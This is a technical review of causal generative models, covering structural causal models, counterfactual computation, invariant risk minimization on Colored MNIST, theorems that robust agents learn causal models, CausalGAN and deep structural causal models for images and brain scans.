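# Causal structure in deep generative models and its effect on robustness and interpretability

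## Generative models, causal models and the proposal to combine them

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, medical scans or rows of a table, to produce new examples that resemble them. It reproduces the statistical patterns in its training data. If nearly everyone with a moustache in the training photographs is a man, the same is true of the photographs it generates. A causal model instead describes which features of a system produce which others, and therefore what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Since about 2017 researchers have combined the two in *causal generative models*, where cause-and-effect equations link the variables that a neural network turns into an image or a record. They hope that such models will answer causal questions, keep working when the data change, and make sense to the people who use them. These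 are separate claims, although the literature often treats them as one.

### From noise to data and back

*Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a procedure that deep generative models share. The model draws random numbers from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve), and a network transforms them into a sample. These numbers are called *latent variables* because they never appear in the data. In an ordinary model, an individual latent variable need not mean anything. Four families of model follow this procedure, and they differ in how they train the network and in whether they provide a way to recover the latent variables from a finished sample.

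A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains two networks together. The encoder maps an image to a distribution over plausible latent values, and the decoder maps latent values to an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder for differing from a fixed prior distribution. The encoder recovers an image's latent values only approximately. A *normalizing flow* uses a single invertible function, x = T(z), where the latent z has as many dimensions as the data x. The probability density of a data point is then p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|, where the Jacobian determinant det J measures how much T stretches or squeezes space around z. Inverting T recovers z exactly, but every step of T must be invertible and have a determinant that is fast to compute, which limits the functions a flow can express.

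In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This training provides neither a density nor a way to recover the noise behind an image. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of methods for counterfactual inference, GANs are the only methods that have no way to estimate the noise. A *diffusion model* adds Gaussian noise ε to a training image x₀ in small steps, so that after t steps the image is x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t increases. A network learns to predict the added noise, and the model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step. The original sampler adds new random noise during generation, but a deterministic variant called DDIM can run in reverse to recover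 the starting noise up to numerical error.

### Structural causal models

The standard causal ingredient is the *structural causal model*, or SCM. It has one equation per variable. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, each equation takes the form

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i ("parents") are the direct causes of X_i, and the noise term U_i covers every other influence on it. The function f_i is the variable's *mechanism*. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*, which must contain no cycles. Most work on generative models also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out any unmeasured factor that influences two of the modelled variables at once.

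An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. The operation do(X = x), called a hard intervention, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. A soft intervention changes how X depends on its causes without completely removing the dependence. Schölkopf and colleagues use umbrellas to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

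In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorted causal questions into three levels. *Seeing* concerns association, P(y | x), such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. *Doing* concerns intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. *Imagining* concerns counterfactuals, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below. Pearl held that the reverse is not true, and a later theorem made this claim precise.

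### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is about one particular case, and an SCM gives a mechanical procedure for computing it. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls the steps abduction, action and prediction. For example, suppose an SCM has Y = 2X + U, where the noise U has mean zero and is independent of X. If we observe a case with X = 1 and Y = 3, we can ask what Y would have been in that case had X been 0.

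1. Abduction: infer the noise for this case. Since 3 = 2·1 + U, U must be 1.
2. Action: change the variable. Replace the equation for X with X = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the same noise. Y = 2·0 + 1 = 1.

The average outcome under do(X = 0) is 2·0 + 0 = 0, because the noise averages to zero across the population. The counterfactual is one unit higher because it keeps the noise from the observed case, which was one unit above expectation. In practice, the evidence is often consistent with several values of U. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual outcome is also a distribution.

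The graph alone does not determine such answers. Suppose that X takes only the values 0 and 1, that U is symmetric around zero, and that the mechanism is changed to Y = 2X + U when X = 1 and Y = 2X − U when X = 0. The new SCM has the same graph, generates the same data and predicts the same result for every experiment on X. For the case above, however, it gives Y = −1 instead of 1. More generally, Schölkopf and colleagues note that many combinations of function and noise produce the same conditional distribution. A trial cannot show which combination is right because, as Pearl noted in 2013, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

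With images, the arithmetic becomes a machine-learning problem. X might be a patient's diagnosis, Y a scan with a million pixels, and U everything else about that patient's anatomy. Predicting how this patient's scan would look without the disease requires recovering U from the pixels, and therefore a generator that can map an image back to its noise. According to the related work in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), flows and VAEs were used for this first, followed by diffusion models. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the same three steps with flow matching, a newer technique that learns a continuous path between noise and data. A plain GAN can sample from an intervention, but it needs an additional encoder to produce a counterfactual for an individual scan.

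### The proposal and where it came from

Zhou and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model make up for each other's weaknesses. Deep generative models handle high-dimensional data but extrapolate poorly and are hard to interpret, while causal models are interpretable and support extrapolation but work poorly on raw pixels. They therefore define a causal generative model as one that learns p(x | z, C; θ′) instead of the ordinary p(x | z; θ), where C is an explicit causal structure over the latent variables or the data. They give two reasons for adding C. First, the model can generate samples outside the training distribution. Asking an ordinary model for faces with moustaches produces men, whereas intervening on the moustache, as the early model CausalGAN allowed, also produces women with moustaches. Second, the model is easier to interpret. A model with causal latent variables would represent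 the fact that smiling tends to open the mouth and narrow the eyes, while an ordinary one might treat these as unrelated features.

A second survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023), makes a similar case, with "distribution shift robustness, fairness, and interpretability" as the expected benefits. Its main example is a causal model of brain scans. Researchers could use it to intervene on a labelled factor and observe the effect on the brain's structure, or to simulate patients with tumours unlike any in the training data, which would save some of the cost of collecting and annotating scans. The survey divides the field by whether the causal variables are given as labels, as in *controllable counterfactual generation*, or must be learned from the data, as in *causal representation learning*.

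*On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper that grew out of a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It lists the same benefits but says only that causal generative models "have the potential" to offer them. It also lists the obstacles: the difficulty of discovering causal structure from observational data and of identifying the latent variables with little supervision, a shortage of benchmarks for judging counterfactuals, and assumptions that real applications often violate.

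These three statements are not fully independent. Komanduri and colleagues and Manduchi and colleagues cite Schölkopf and colleagues for the list of benefits, and the position paper refers readers to the two surveys. Their agreement is good evidence that the expectation is widespread but weak evidence that it is correct, because the 2021 article is a review and an argument, and reports no trial of causal generative models.

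Pearl attributes the underlying idea of structural equations to the econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s, and Schölkopf and colleagues credit one of them, Trygve Haavelmo, with the assumption that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. In 2018 Pearl wrote that "the problem of robustness requires a causal model of the environment", a stronger claim than most of his successors make. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) names Kocaoglu and colleagues, who introduced CausalGAN in 2017, as among the first to put an SCM inside a GAN. Much of the work since then has had the practical motive that *CasualSynth* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, describes. With the graph built into the generator, a user can pose interventional and counterfactual questions without retraining it.

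Recent versions of the proposal are broader and more qualified. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, extend it to fairness and privacy, and to large pretrained models. They concede that purely statistical methods may be enough when a developer has one goal and faces a limited set of changes, but argue that causal reasoning is needed when several requirements must hold at once. Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, drop the causal training. They prompt a pretrained vision-language model to name the concepts in a picture, draw the arrows between them and work out the consequences of a change, and then have a text-to-image diffusion model edit the picture. Their "semantic" SCM contains concepts and arrows but no mechanisms, so by the definition above it is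 a causal graph rather than an SCM. Its counterfactuals depend on the vision-language model's estimate of what is plausible.

### Three meanings of robustness

Every version of the proposal is meant to improve robustness, a word that covers at least three properties. One is tolerance of *corrupted inputs*, such as images degraded by camera blur, sensor noise, heavy compression or adversarial attacks (tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations). Manduchi and colleagues treat resistance to such small variations separately from robustness to shifts in the data. The causal argument is weakest for this property. A graph that correctly relates age, disease and anatomy doesn't protect against a blurred scan unless the scanner is also modelled. Schölkopf and colleagues describe blur and brightness changes as simple interventions, but the progress they report in handling them came from data augmentation,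 pretraining and suitable network architectures.

Advocates most often have in mind robustness to *broken spurious correlations*. A classifier may recognise an object partly by its usual surroundings and fail when the object appears somewhere else. The association that helped in training no longer holds, even though the image is sharp and the object is unchanged.

Robustness to *interventions* is the most demanding of the three. It requires predictions to stay accurate when someone sets a variable from outside or alters a mechanism, including in ways that never appeared in the training data. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) compares a regressor that can use every available variable with one that can use only the direct causes of the target, testing both under many random soft interventions of increasing strength. The unrestricted regressor did better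 under weak interventions, because variables that are not causes still carry information about the target. As the interventions grew stronger, its worst-case error rose rapidly, while that of the causal regressor stayed level. The better choice therefore depends on how large a change one expects.

Binkyte and colleagues define robustness as bounded loss across a family of environments, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the family. It should also specify which model is meant to be robust. A generator can answer an interventional question by drawing women with moustaches, but Zhou and colleagues, discussing CausalGAN, say it is still open whether a classifier trained on those pictures makes fewer mistakes on new data.

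### Three meanings of interpretability

Komanduri and colleagues distinguish two senses of interpretability, and a third is common in the wider literature. In the first, the *latent variables have names*, such as age and lesion size, and a person can read the arrows between them. Named variables are easier to interpret than anonymous Gaussian ones, but the gain is limited because the mechanisms in most causal generative models are neural networks. A reader can see that age influences lesion size but not how.

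In the second sense, a model is interpretable if its *output is controllable*. For example, changing the variable called age should make the face older without changing anything that does not depend on age. A model can have this kind of control without correctly named variables, or the reverse. A text-to-image model responds to the word "older" without having any latent variable for age, and changing a correctly named variable may still alter the hair when it should alter only the skin.

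The third sense is *counterfactual explanation*, which accounts for an outcome by showing what would have changed it. A doctor might see a patient's scan next to the same scan without the lesion, and learn that the diagnostic software would have classified the second as healthy. Binkyte and colleagues describe the general requirement as selective, meaning that the output should change predictably with relevant changes and be unaffected by irrelevant ones.

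Explanations of this kind are the hardest to check. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to research on the inner workings of language models. They argue that experiments that edit a model's internal activations support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Generated images present the same difficulty. Two causal generative models can fit all the available scans equally well but, like the two equations for Y above, give different results for how one patient's scan would have looked without the disease.

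## Why learning correlations may limit robustness

Pearl's claim that robustness requires a causal model rests on three premises. First, different causal models can produce the same data but predict different effects of changing the system. Second, most real changes alter only a few mechanisms, so predictions that depend only on the others stay accurate. Third, ordinary training does not select for such predictions, because it uses any pattern that lowers the error on the training data. The first premise is a theorem, the second is a hypothesis about the world, and the third holds for some data sets but not others.

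### Different causal models can fit the same data

Suppose that X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is Gaussian, independent of X, and has mean 0 and variance 0.36. Then Y has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. In the reverse model, Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise has the same distribution as before but is independent of Y. This model gives the same means, variances and covariance. These determine a joint Gaussian distribution completely, so the two models generate the same distribution of data.

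The two models give different predictions when someone sets X to 2. If X causes Y, then Y has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, whose mean stays at 0. Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, analyzes the general form of this example and points out that even an infinitely powerful discriminator could not distinguish the two models using observational data. A GAN could therefore match its training data perfectly and still have the causal direction backwards.

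Because of this ambiguity, we cannot tell from the training data how well a regression will predict Y when we intervene on X. A regression on data from either model predicts Y as 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Under do(X = 2), it predicts 1.6. The error stays at 0.36 if X causes Y, but rises to 1.6² + 1 = 3.56 if Y causes X.

An experiment can settle this disagreement, unlike one over a counterfactual. Eslami extends the example to three variables in a row, where setting the middle one shows which way both arrows point, because only the variables it affects change. Four variables in a row allow eight arrangements of arrows. In a noise-free simulation, Eslami found the right arrangement after an average of 1.5 experiments by always choosing the experiment for which the remaining arrangements' predictions differed most. Choosing experiments at random took an average of 2.24.

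The Gaussian pair is typical. According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2020, data from one of Pearl's levels almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all SCMs, as single points do on a line.

Large neural networks do not escape this limit, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved this for *neural causal models*, which are SCMs in which every mechanism is a feedforward network and every noise term is uniform between 0 and 1. Several variables may share a noise term, so the definition allows for unmeasured common causes. For variables with finitely many values, Xia and colleagues showed that every SCM has a neural causal model that matches it at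 all three of Pearl's levels. They also showed that, for almost every SCM, other neural causal models match it at a lower level but differ from it at a higher one. A network can therefore represent the right model, but it can also represent wrong ones that fit the data equally well.

The theorem is about whole levels, so observational data may still be enough to answer a particular interventional question. It also assumes the learner knows nothing beyond the data. Xia and colleagues relax that assumption by supplying a causal graph. Their algorithm checks whether the graph and the data together determine a given effect and, if so, estimates it.

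### Changes that leave most mechanisms intact

Robustness depends on some mechanisms staying the same when the environment changes. Schölkopf and colleagues start from the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which holds that changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. From this they derive the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that the differences between two data sets usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. A model with modules that match these mechanisms would have to relearn only those few in a new environment, so it should need fewer examples.

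The Gaussian example shows why the direction of the arrow matters for robustness. Suppose that X causes Y, and that X has variance 4 in a new population instead of 1. The mechanism for Y has not changed, so the slope of Y on X is still 0.8 and the noise variance is still 0.36. Only the variance of X changes in the correct model. In a model with the arrow reversed, which combines a distribution for Y with a regression of X on Y, all three parameters change. The variance of Y rises from 1 to 2.92, the slope from 0.8 to about 1.10, and the noise variance from 0.36 to about 0.49.

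The same arithmetic offers a way to learn the causal direction without an experiment, which limits how far the hierarchy theorem applies in practice. Someone who had data from both populations and assumed that only one mechanism had changed could infer that X causes Y. Schölkopf and colleagues place such data between observational and interventional data, because the researcher only observed but something changed the distribution. Data pooled from many hospitals or cameras fit this description, and text can even include the results of experiments, which matters for the language models discussed later. The theorem remains true, but many training sets do not meet its premise of purely observational data. Pearl's own claim about deep learning, as Xia and colleagues quote it, also applies to systems only "as long as they use only rung-one data", meaning observational data.

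By shuffling their data, researchers can easily lose track of which patterns hold for every source and which hold only for some. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its compilers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures, which also makes the test easier to pass.

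The sparse shift hypothesis also has exceptions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) note that interventions do not naturally represent changes in the set of variables or selection bias, where a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables. A sparse change can also have large effects. A new scanner alters only the mechanism that turns anatomy into an image, but it can affect every pixel.

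### Predicting an outcome from its causes

If the mechanism for an outcome stays fixed while others change, a predictor can either use only the causes of the outcome or also use its effects. Arjovsky and colleagues compare the two in a small system:

X₁ := Gaussian noise with variance σ²

Y := X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²

X₂ := Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives the prediction Ŷ = X₁ for any σ². Regressing Y on both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), so the weights depend on the environment. At σ² = 10 they are 1/11 and 10/11, and the prediction relies almost entirely on the effect. The equations give the following mean squared errors when both predictors are fitted at σ² = 10 and conditions then change.

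| Conditions at test | Cause only | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| No change (σ² = 10) | 10 | 0.91 |
| Noise variance doubles (σ² = 20) | 20 | 0.99 |
| Someone holds X₂ at 0 | 10 | 18.3 |
| Someone holds X₂ at 100 | 10 | about 8,300 |

The doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) proves the general result behind the bottom half of the table. If any intervention may occur on any variable except Y, and Y's own mechanism stays the same, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses only the direct causes of Y. In the example, this is because if a predictor gives X₂ any weight, an intervention can make its error arbitrarily large by moving X₂ far enough.

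This theorem depends on both conditions. If the mechanism for Y changes, the causal predictor fails too. Arjovsky notes that if only some of the other interventions can occur, the causal predictor may be one of many that each perform equally well across all environments, and some of these may be more accurate.

The top half of the table shows how much preparing for the worst case increases error when the mechanism for X₂ holds. Under unchanged conditions, the causal predictor has eleven times the error of the predictor that uses the effect, X₂. When the noise variance doubles, the latter's weights are no longer quite optimal, but its error is still only a twentieth of the causal predictor's. Using the effect is therefore better when the noise is expected to vary but the mechanism for X₂ is not. Doctors routinely diagnose influenza from effects such as fever and cough, which are useful because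 the biology that links infection to symptoms differs little between clinics. A diagnosis based only on causes, such as exposure to an infected person, would usually be much less accurate. Theory alone cannot establish which kind of change is more common in practice, but the field tests covered later provide some evidence.

An image may contain no causes of its label for a model to use. If the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour produced the image, and every informative pixel is an effect of the tumour. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one speaker argues that most image labels are different. Human annotators produce them by looking at the picture, so the pixels cause the label, and the relation between the two should be fairly stable. On that view, ordinary training has a good chance of being robust already, at least where the annotators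 agree and the training images cover the cases that will come up.

### Colour as a shortcut

Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cows from camels by whether the landscape is pasture or desert, and so fails on a cow standing on a beach. To study such shortcuts under controlled conditions, they built a task called Colored MNIST. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green to match its resulting label, but the colour is wrong for 20% of digits in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label with 85% accuracy on average in training but only 10% at test, while perfect recognition of the digits' shapes would give 75% in all three environments. Since the label depends on the shape and the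 colour depends on the label, shape is a cause of the label and colour is an effect.

The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues report.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal predictor that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

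The model from ordinary training scored close to what a predictor using only colour would score, and it did far worse than guessing at test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, the ordinary predictor is wrong exactly 90% of the time once the colours flip.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is the remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues propose. It looks for features of the image on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Colour fails this requirement, because red means label 1 with 80% probability in one environment and 90% in the other, and the best classifier has to be more confident in the second. Shape passes, because it is right 75% of the time in both. In practice, the method minimises

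Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1,

where Φ is the network, R^e is its error in environment e, and w is a number that rescales its output. The gradient measures how much the error in one environment would fall if the output were rescaled for that environment alone. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises such differences. IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, but it needs no causal graph and generates no images. Its success on this task is evidence for invariance as a training aim, and only indirectly for causal generative models.

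The result also depends on the task's 25% label noise. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour only 80% or 90% of the time, so minimising the training error would favour shape. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues note that if some rule has zero error in every environment, ordinary training on enough varied data can find it. They add that spurious patterns are often simpler than the real ones, so a network with too few examples may learn them anyway.

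Even on this task, the better method depends on how often the colours flip. If each method keeps its training accuracy when conditions do not change, ordinary training is more accurate on average when fewer than a quarter of future images come from the flipped environment. Above that share, IRM is more accurate.

IRM's advantage did not carry over to a similar task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied it to coloured digits with two colours per label. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, while a classifier given the digits in greyscale "worked perfectly". Using greyscale also worked better than IRM in the original experiment. When a developer knows what the shortcut is, removing it from the data can be more effective than using an algorithm to find it.

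Whether ordinary training fails also depends on why colour and label are associated. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the original task, in which the label affects the colour, with new versions of it. In one version, a common factor influences both. In another, the association comes from how the images were selected, and the probability of a label given the whole image is the same in every environment. If an ordinary classifier learned this probability correctly, what it learned would still apply at test time.

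### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal knowledge seems able to help with robustness, for the reasons above. Richens and Everitt asked whether robustness is possible without it. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The environment then undergoes *local interventions*, or random mixtures of them. A local intervention applies a function to a variable's value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or turning yes into no. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and chooses a decision rule in response.

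They proved that if the agent's rules are optimal under all such interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility from those rules alone. If the agent has small regret, the reconstruction has an error proportional to the regret and may miss weak arrows. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find rules with low regret.

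The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose that decision A is better by 3 units of utility under one intervention, and decision B is better by 1 unit under another. If the first intervention occurs with probability q and the second otherwise, an optimal agent switches between A and B when 3q = 1 − q, or q = 1/4. An observer who sees the switch at 1/4 can infer that the first advantage is three times the second. Enough such comparisons yield equations that determine the whole model.

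The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent has low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
- Its decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This is true of classifying a scan but not of driving a car.
- The best decision depends on how the environment is distributed.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the environment is not one of a measure-zero set of exceptions.

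*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the restriction on decisions that affect the environment. Richens and Everitt point out that assuming the agent knows which intervention has occurred makes its task easier, so any knowledge needed under this assumption is also needed when the intervention is unknown. This leaves open where the knowledge is stored. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that sees only its own history, so its information about the world must be in its memory.

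A follow-up concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents in a finite, fully observed environment whose rules do not change and where every state can be reached from every other. Each agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They proved that the agent's choices determine the probability P of every transition between states to within

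√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent that can handle 51-step goals, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not learn these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

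The 2025 theorem gives a weaker kind of model than the 2024 one. Transition probabilities describe what follows from each action, but they don't always show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Both theorems hold for any agent that performs well enough, whatever its training or architecture, so they do not imply that developers must build in causal structure by hand. An ordinary network that became robust by training on varied data would also satisfy them. As Richens and Everitt note, however, an incentive to learn a causal model does not make one learnable, and if the training data leave the model undetermined, the agent cannot generalise to all the shifts. The missing information can come from a graph supplied by an expert,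 from experiments, or from data collected in sufficiently different environments.

The theorems also give limited support to the hope that robust systems will be interpretable. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an understandable causal model from any sufficiently robust system. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the term "world model" because the proof concerns only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but this does not show that the agent contains such a model as a separate part or consults it when deciding. Richens and colleagues likewise say their own theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

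Whether giving a model the causal structure helps can depend on which conditions change. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested models with a causal mask, which restricts the variables that may influence one another. The mask made no difference when only the agents' policy changed, and helped most when the joint state of the environment shifted. It also limited the spread of errors when the agents could see only part of their surroundings. However, the paper attributes transfer to new conditions mainly to soft interventions, and reports that altering the correct mask made transfer much worse.

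## Generators built around known causal variables

When observational data do not determine the causal structure, an expert can supply it. The developer labels every causal variable in each training example and draws a causal graph that links the labels to one another and to the image. The model then learns the mechanisms during training. Once it fits the data, it can simulate interventions. To generate a counterfactual, it must also recover the noise that produced a particular image, and the main designs differ in how they do this.

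### Labels first, then the face

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) generates faces in two stages, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as Male, Smiling and Mustache. The first stage is a GAN called the *Causal Controller*, which generates only labels. It has a small network for each label, and the causal graph determines which other labels each network takes as input. The network for Mustache, for example, takes the value of Male and some random noise. The second stage is a GAN that turns a set of labels and more noise into a face.

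To intervene on a label, a user fixes its value in the Causal Controller, lets the downstream labels change accordingly, and passes the result to the second stage. To condition on a label, the user generates many sets of labels and keeps those with the desired value. The graph contains the arrow Male → Mustache, so do(Mustache = 1) leaves the share of men at 42%, as in the whole data set, while conditioning on Mustache = 1 raises it to almost 100%. The difference between intervening and conditioning is smaller for the arrow Smiling → Mouth Slightly Open. Forcing the mouth open leaves 48% of people smiling, while selecting faces with open mouths raises the share to 76%.

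Two extra networks make the faces match their labels. The *Labeler* learns to predict the labels of real photographs, and the *Anti-Labeler* learns to predict the labels behind generated ones. Training rewards the generator when the Labeler classifies its images correctly and penalises it when the Anti-Labeler does. Without this penalty, the generator could satisfy the Labeler with a few stereotyped faces, such as the same face whenever Eyeglasses = 1. When both networks are as accurate as possible, their terms in the generator's loss add up to

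E_{x∼p_g} [ KL( p_g(l | x) ‖ p_data(l | x) ) ],

where l is the label, p_g describes generated images and p_data real ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. This part of the loss is therefore lowest when generated images are exactly as hard to label as real ones. Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that the best possible generator reproduces the real distribution of images for each label. In practice they faded out the Anti-Labeler's term early in training, because later on it worked against the Labeler.

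The proof assumes that every combination of labels has a positive probability, but CelebA has no women labelled as having moustaches. The training data therefore do not determine what such a woman should look like. Kocaoglu and colleagues say their model can produce these faces when it has not trained for very long. The graph ensures that the right share of the moustached faces are women, but the appearance of these women depends on how well the generator combines features that never occur together in the training data.

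### Making the noise recoverable

CausalGAN cannot infer the noise behind a given photograph, so it cannot show how a particular person would look with a moustache. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) addresses this by giving each variable its own network, of a type that makes it possible to infer that variable's noise.

For a single number, such as a patient's age, they used a normalizing flow. The mechanism x = f(ε; pa) is invertible in the noise ε for any values pa of the variable's causes, so ε = f⁻¹(x; pa) exactly. Flows are expensive for images because every layer must have as many dimensions as the image. For these they used a VAE and divided the noise into two parts. A short vector z, with 16 numbers in their first experiment, covers overall features such as handwriting style. A second vector u has one number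 per pixel and covers whatever the decoder misses:

x = μ(z; pa) + σu,

where μ is the image that the decoder predicts and σ is a constant. The encoder estimates z only approximately. Given that estimate, u = (x − μ)/σ follows exactly. Keeping both parts of the noise and changing the causes from pa to pa′ gives the counterfactual image

x′ = x + [ μ(z; pa′) − μ(z; pa) ].

The model adds the difference between two decoder predictions to the original picture. This preserves fine detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, whereas an ordinary VAE would return only the blurry μ. If the causes do not change, the model returns the original exactly, even when its estimate of z is poor, so an exact match is not evidence that the model has recovered the right noise.

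Pawlowski and colleagues also describe a GAN version with an added encoder. They did not test it, but they report that Dash and Sharma later got comparable results with it.

### Following one digit

Nobody can observe a real counterfactual, so Pawlowski and colleagues built a data set in which they could calculate it. They altered the stroke thickness t and the brightness i of MNIST digits according to the equations

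t := 0.5 + ε_T

i := 191 · s(0.5ε_I + 2t − 5) + 64

Here ε_T follows a gamma distribution with mean 2, ε_I is a standard Gaussian, and s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Thicker digits are therefore brighter. A third equation applies the thickness and brightness to an ordinary MNIST digit, which serves as the noise term for the image.

Suppose that a thin seven has thickness 1.5 and brightness 99, and we ask how it would look with its thickness increased by 2.

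1. Abduction: (99 − 64)/191 is about 0.18, which is s(−1.5). Since 0.5ε_I + 3 − 5 = −1.5, the noise ε_I is 1. This seven is brighter than a typical digit of its thickness, which would have brightness 87.
2. Action: set t to 3.5.
3. Prediction: the new brightness is 191 · s(0.5 + 7 − 5) + 64, or about 241. A typical digit of this thickness would have brightness 232.

The true counterfactual image is the same handwritten seven with thickness 3.5 and brightness 241. A trained model follows the same steps using mechanisms it has learned from the data. The table compares three models given different arrows. The fit is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so higher is better. The error is the average difference per pixel from the true counterfactual, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

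| Model | Arrows | Fit | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | −5,925.3 | 41.6 |
| Conditional | Thickness and brightness to image | −5,526.5 | 31.8 |
| Full | The same, plus thickness to brightness | −5,692.9 | 17.6 |

The independent model leaves the picture unchanged, so its error of 41.6 is the error from doing nothing. The conditional model thickens the seven but keeps its old brightness. The full model changes both thickness and brightness, and its error is less than half of 41.6, though still four times its error when reconstructing an unaltered digit. The conditional model has the best fit, so a developer who chose by fit alone would pick a model with nearly twice the full model's counterfactual error. Pawlowski and colleagues compared a correct causal arrow with a missing one but did not test a wrong one.

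Pawlowski and colleagues also applied the method to 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study, and used 70% of them for training. The causal variables were age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain). Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the ventricles slightly and shrank the brain, while the folds of the cortex kept their pattern. These changes are plausible, but there was no true image to compare them with. They suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate check.

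### One flow for all the variables

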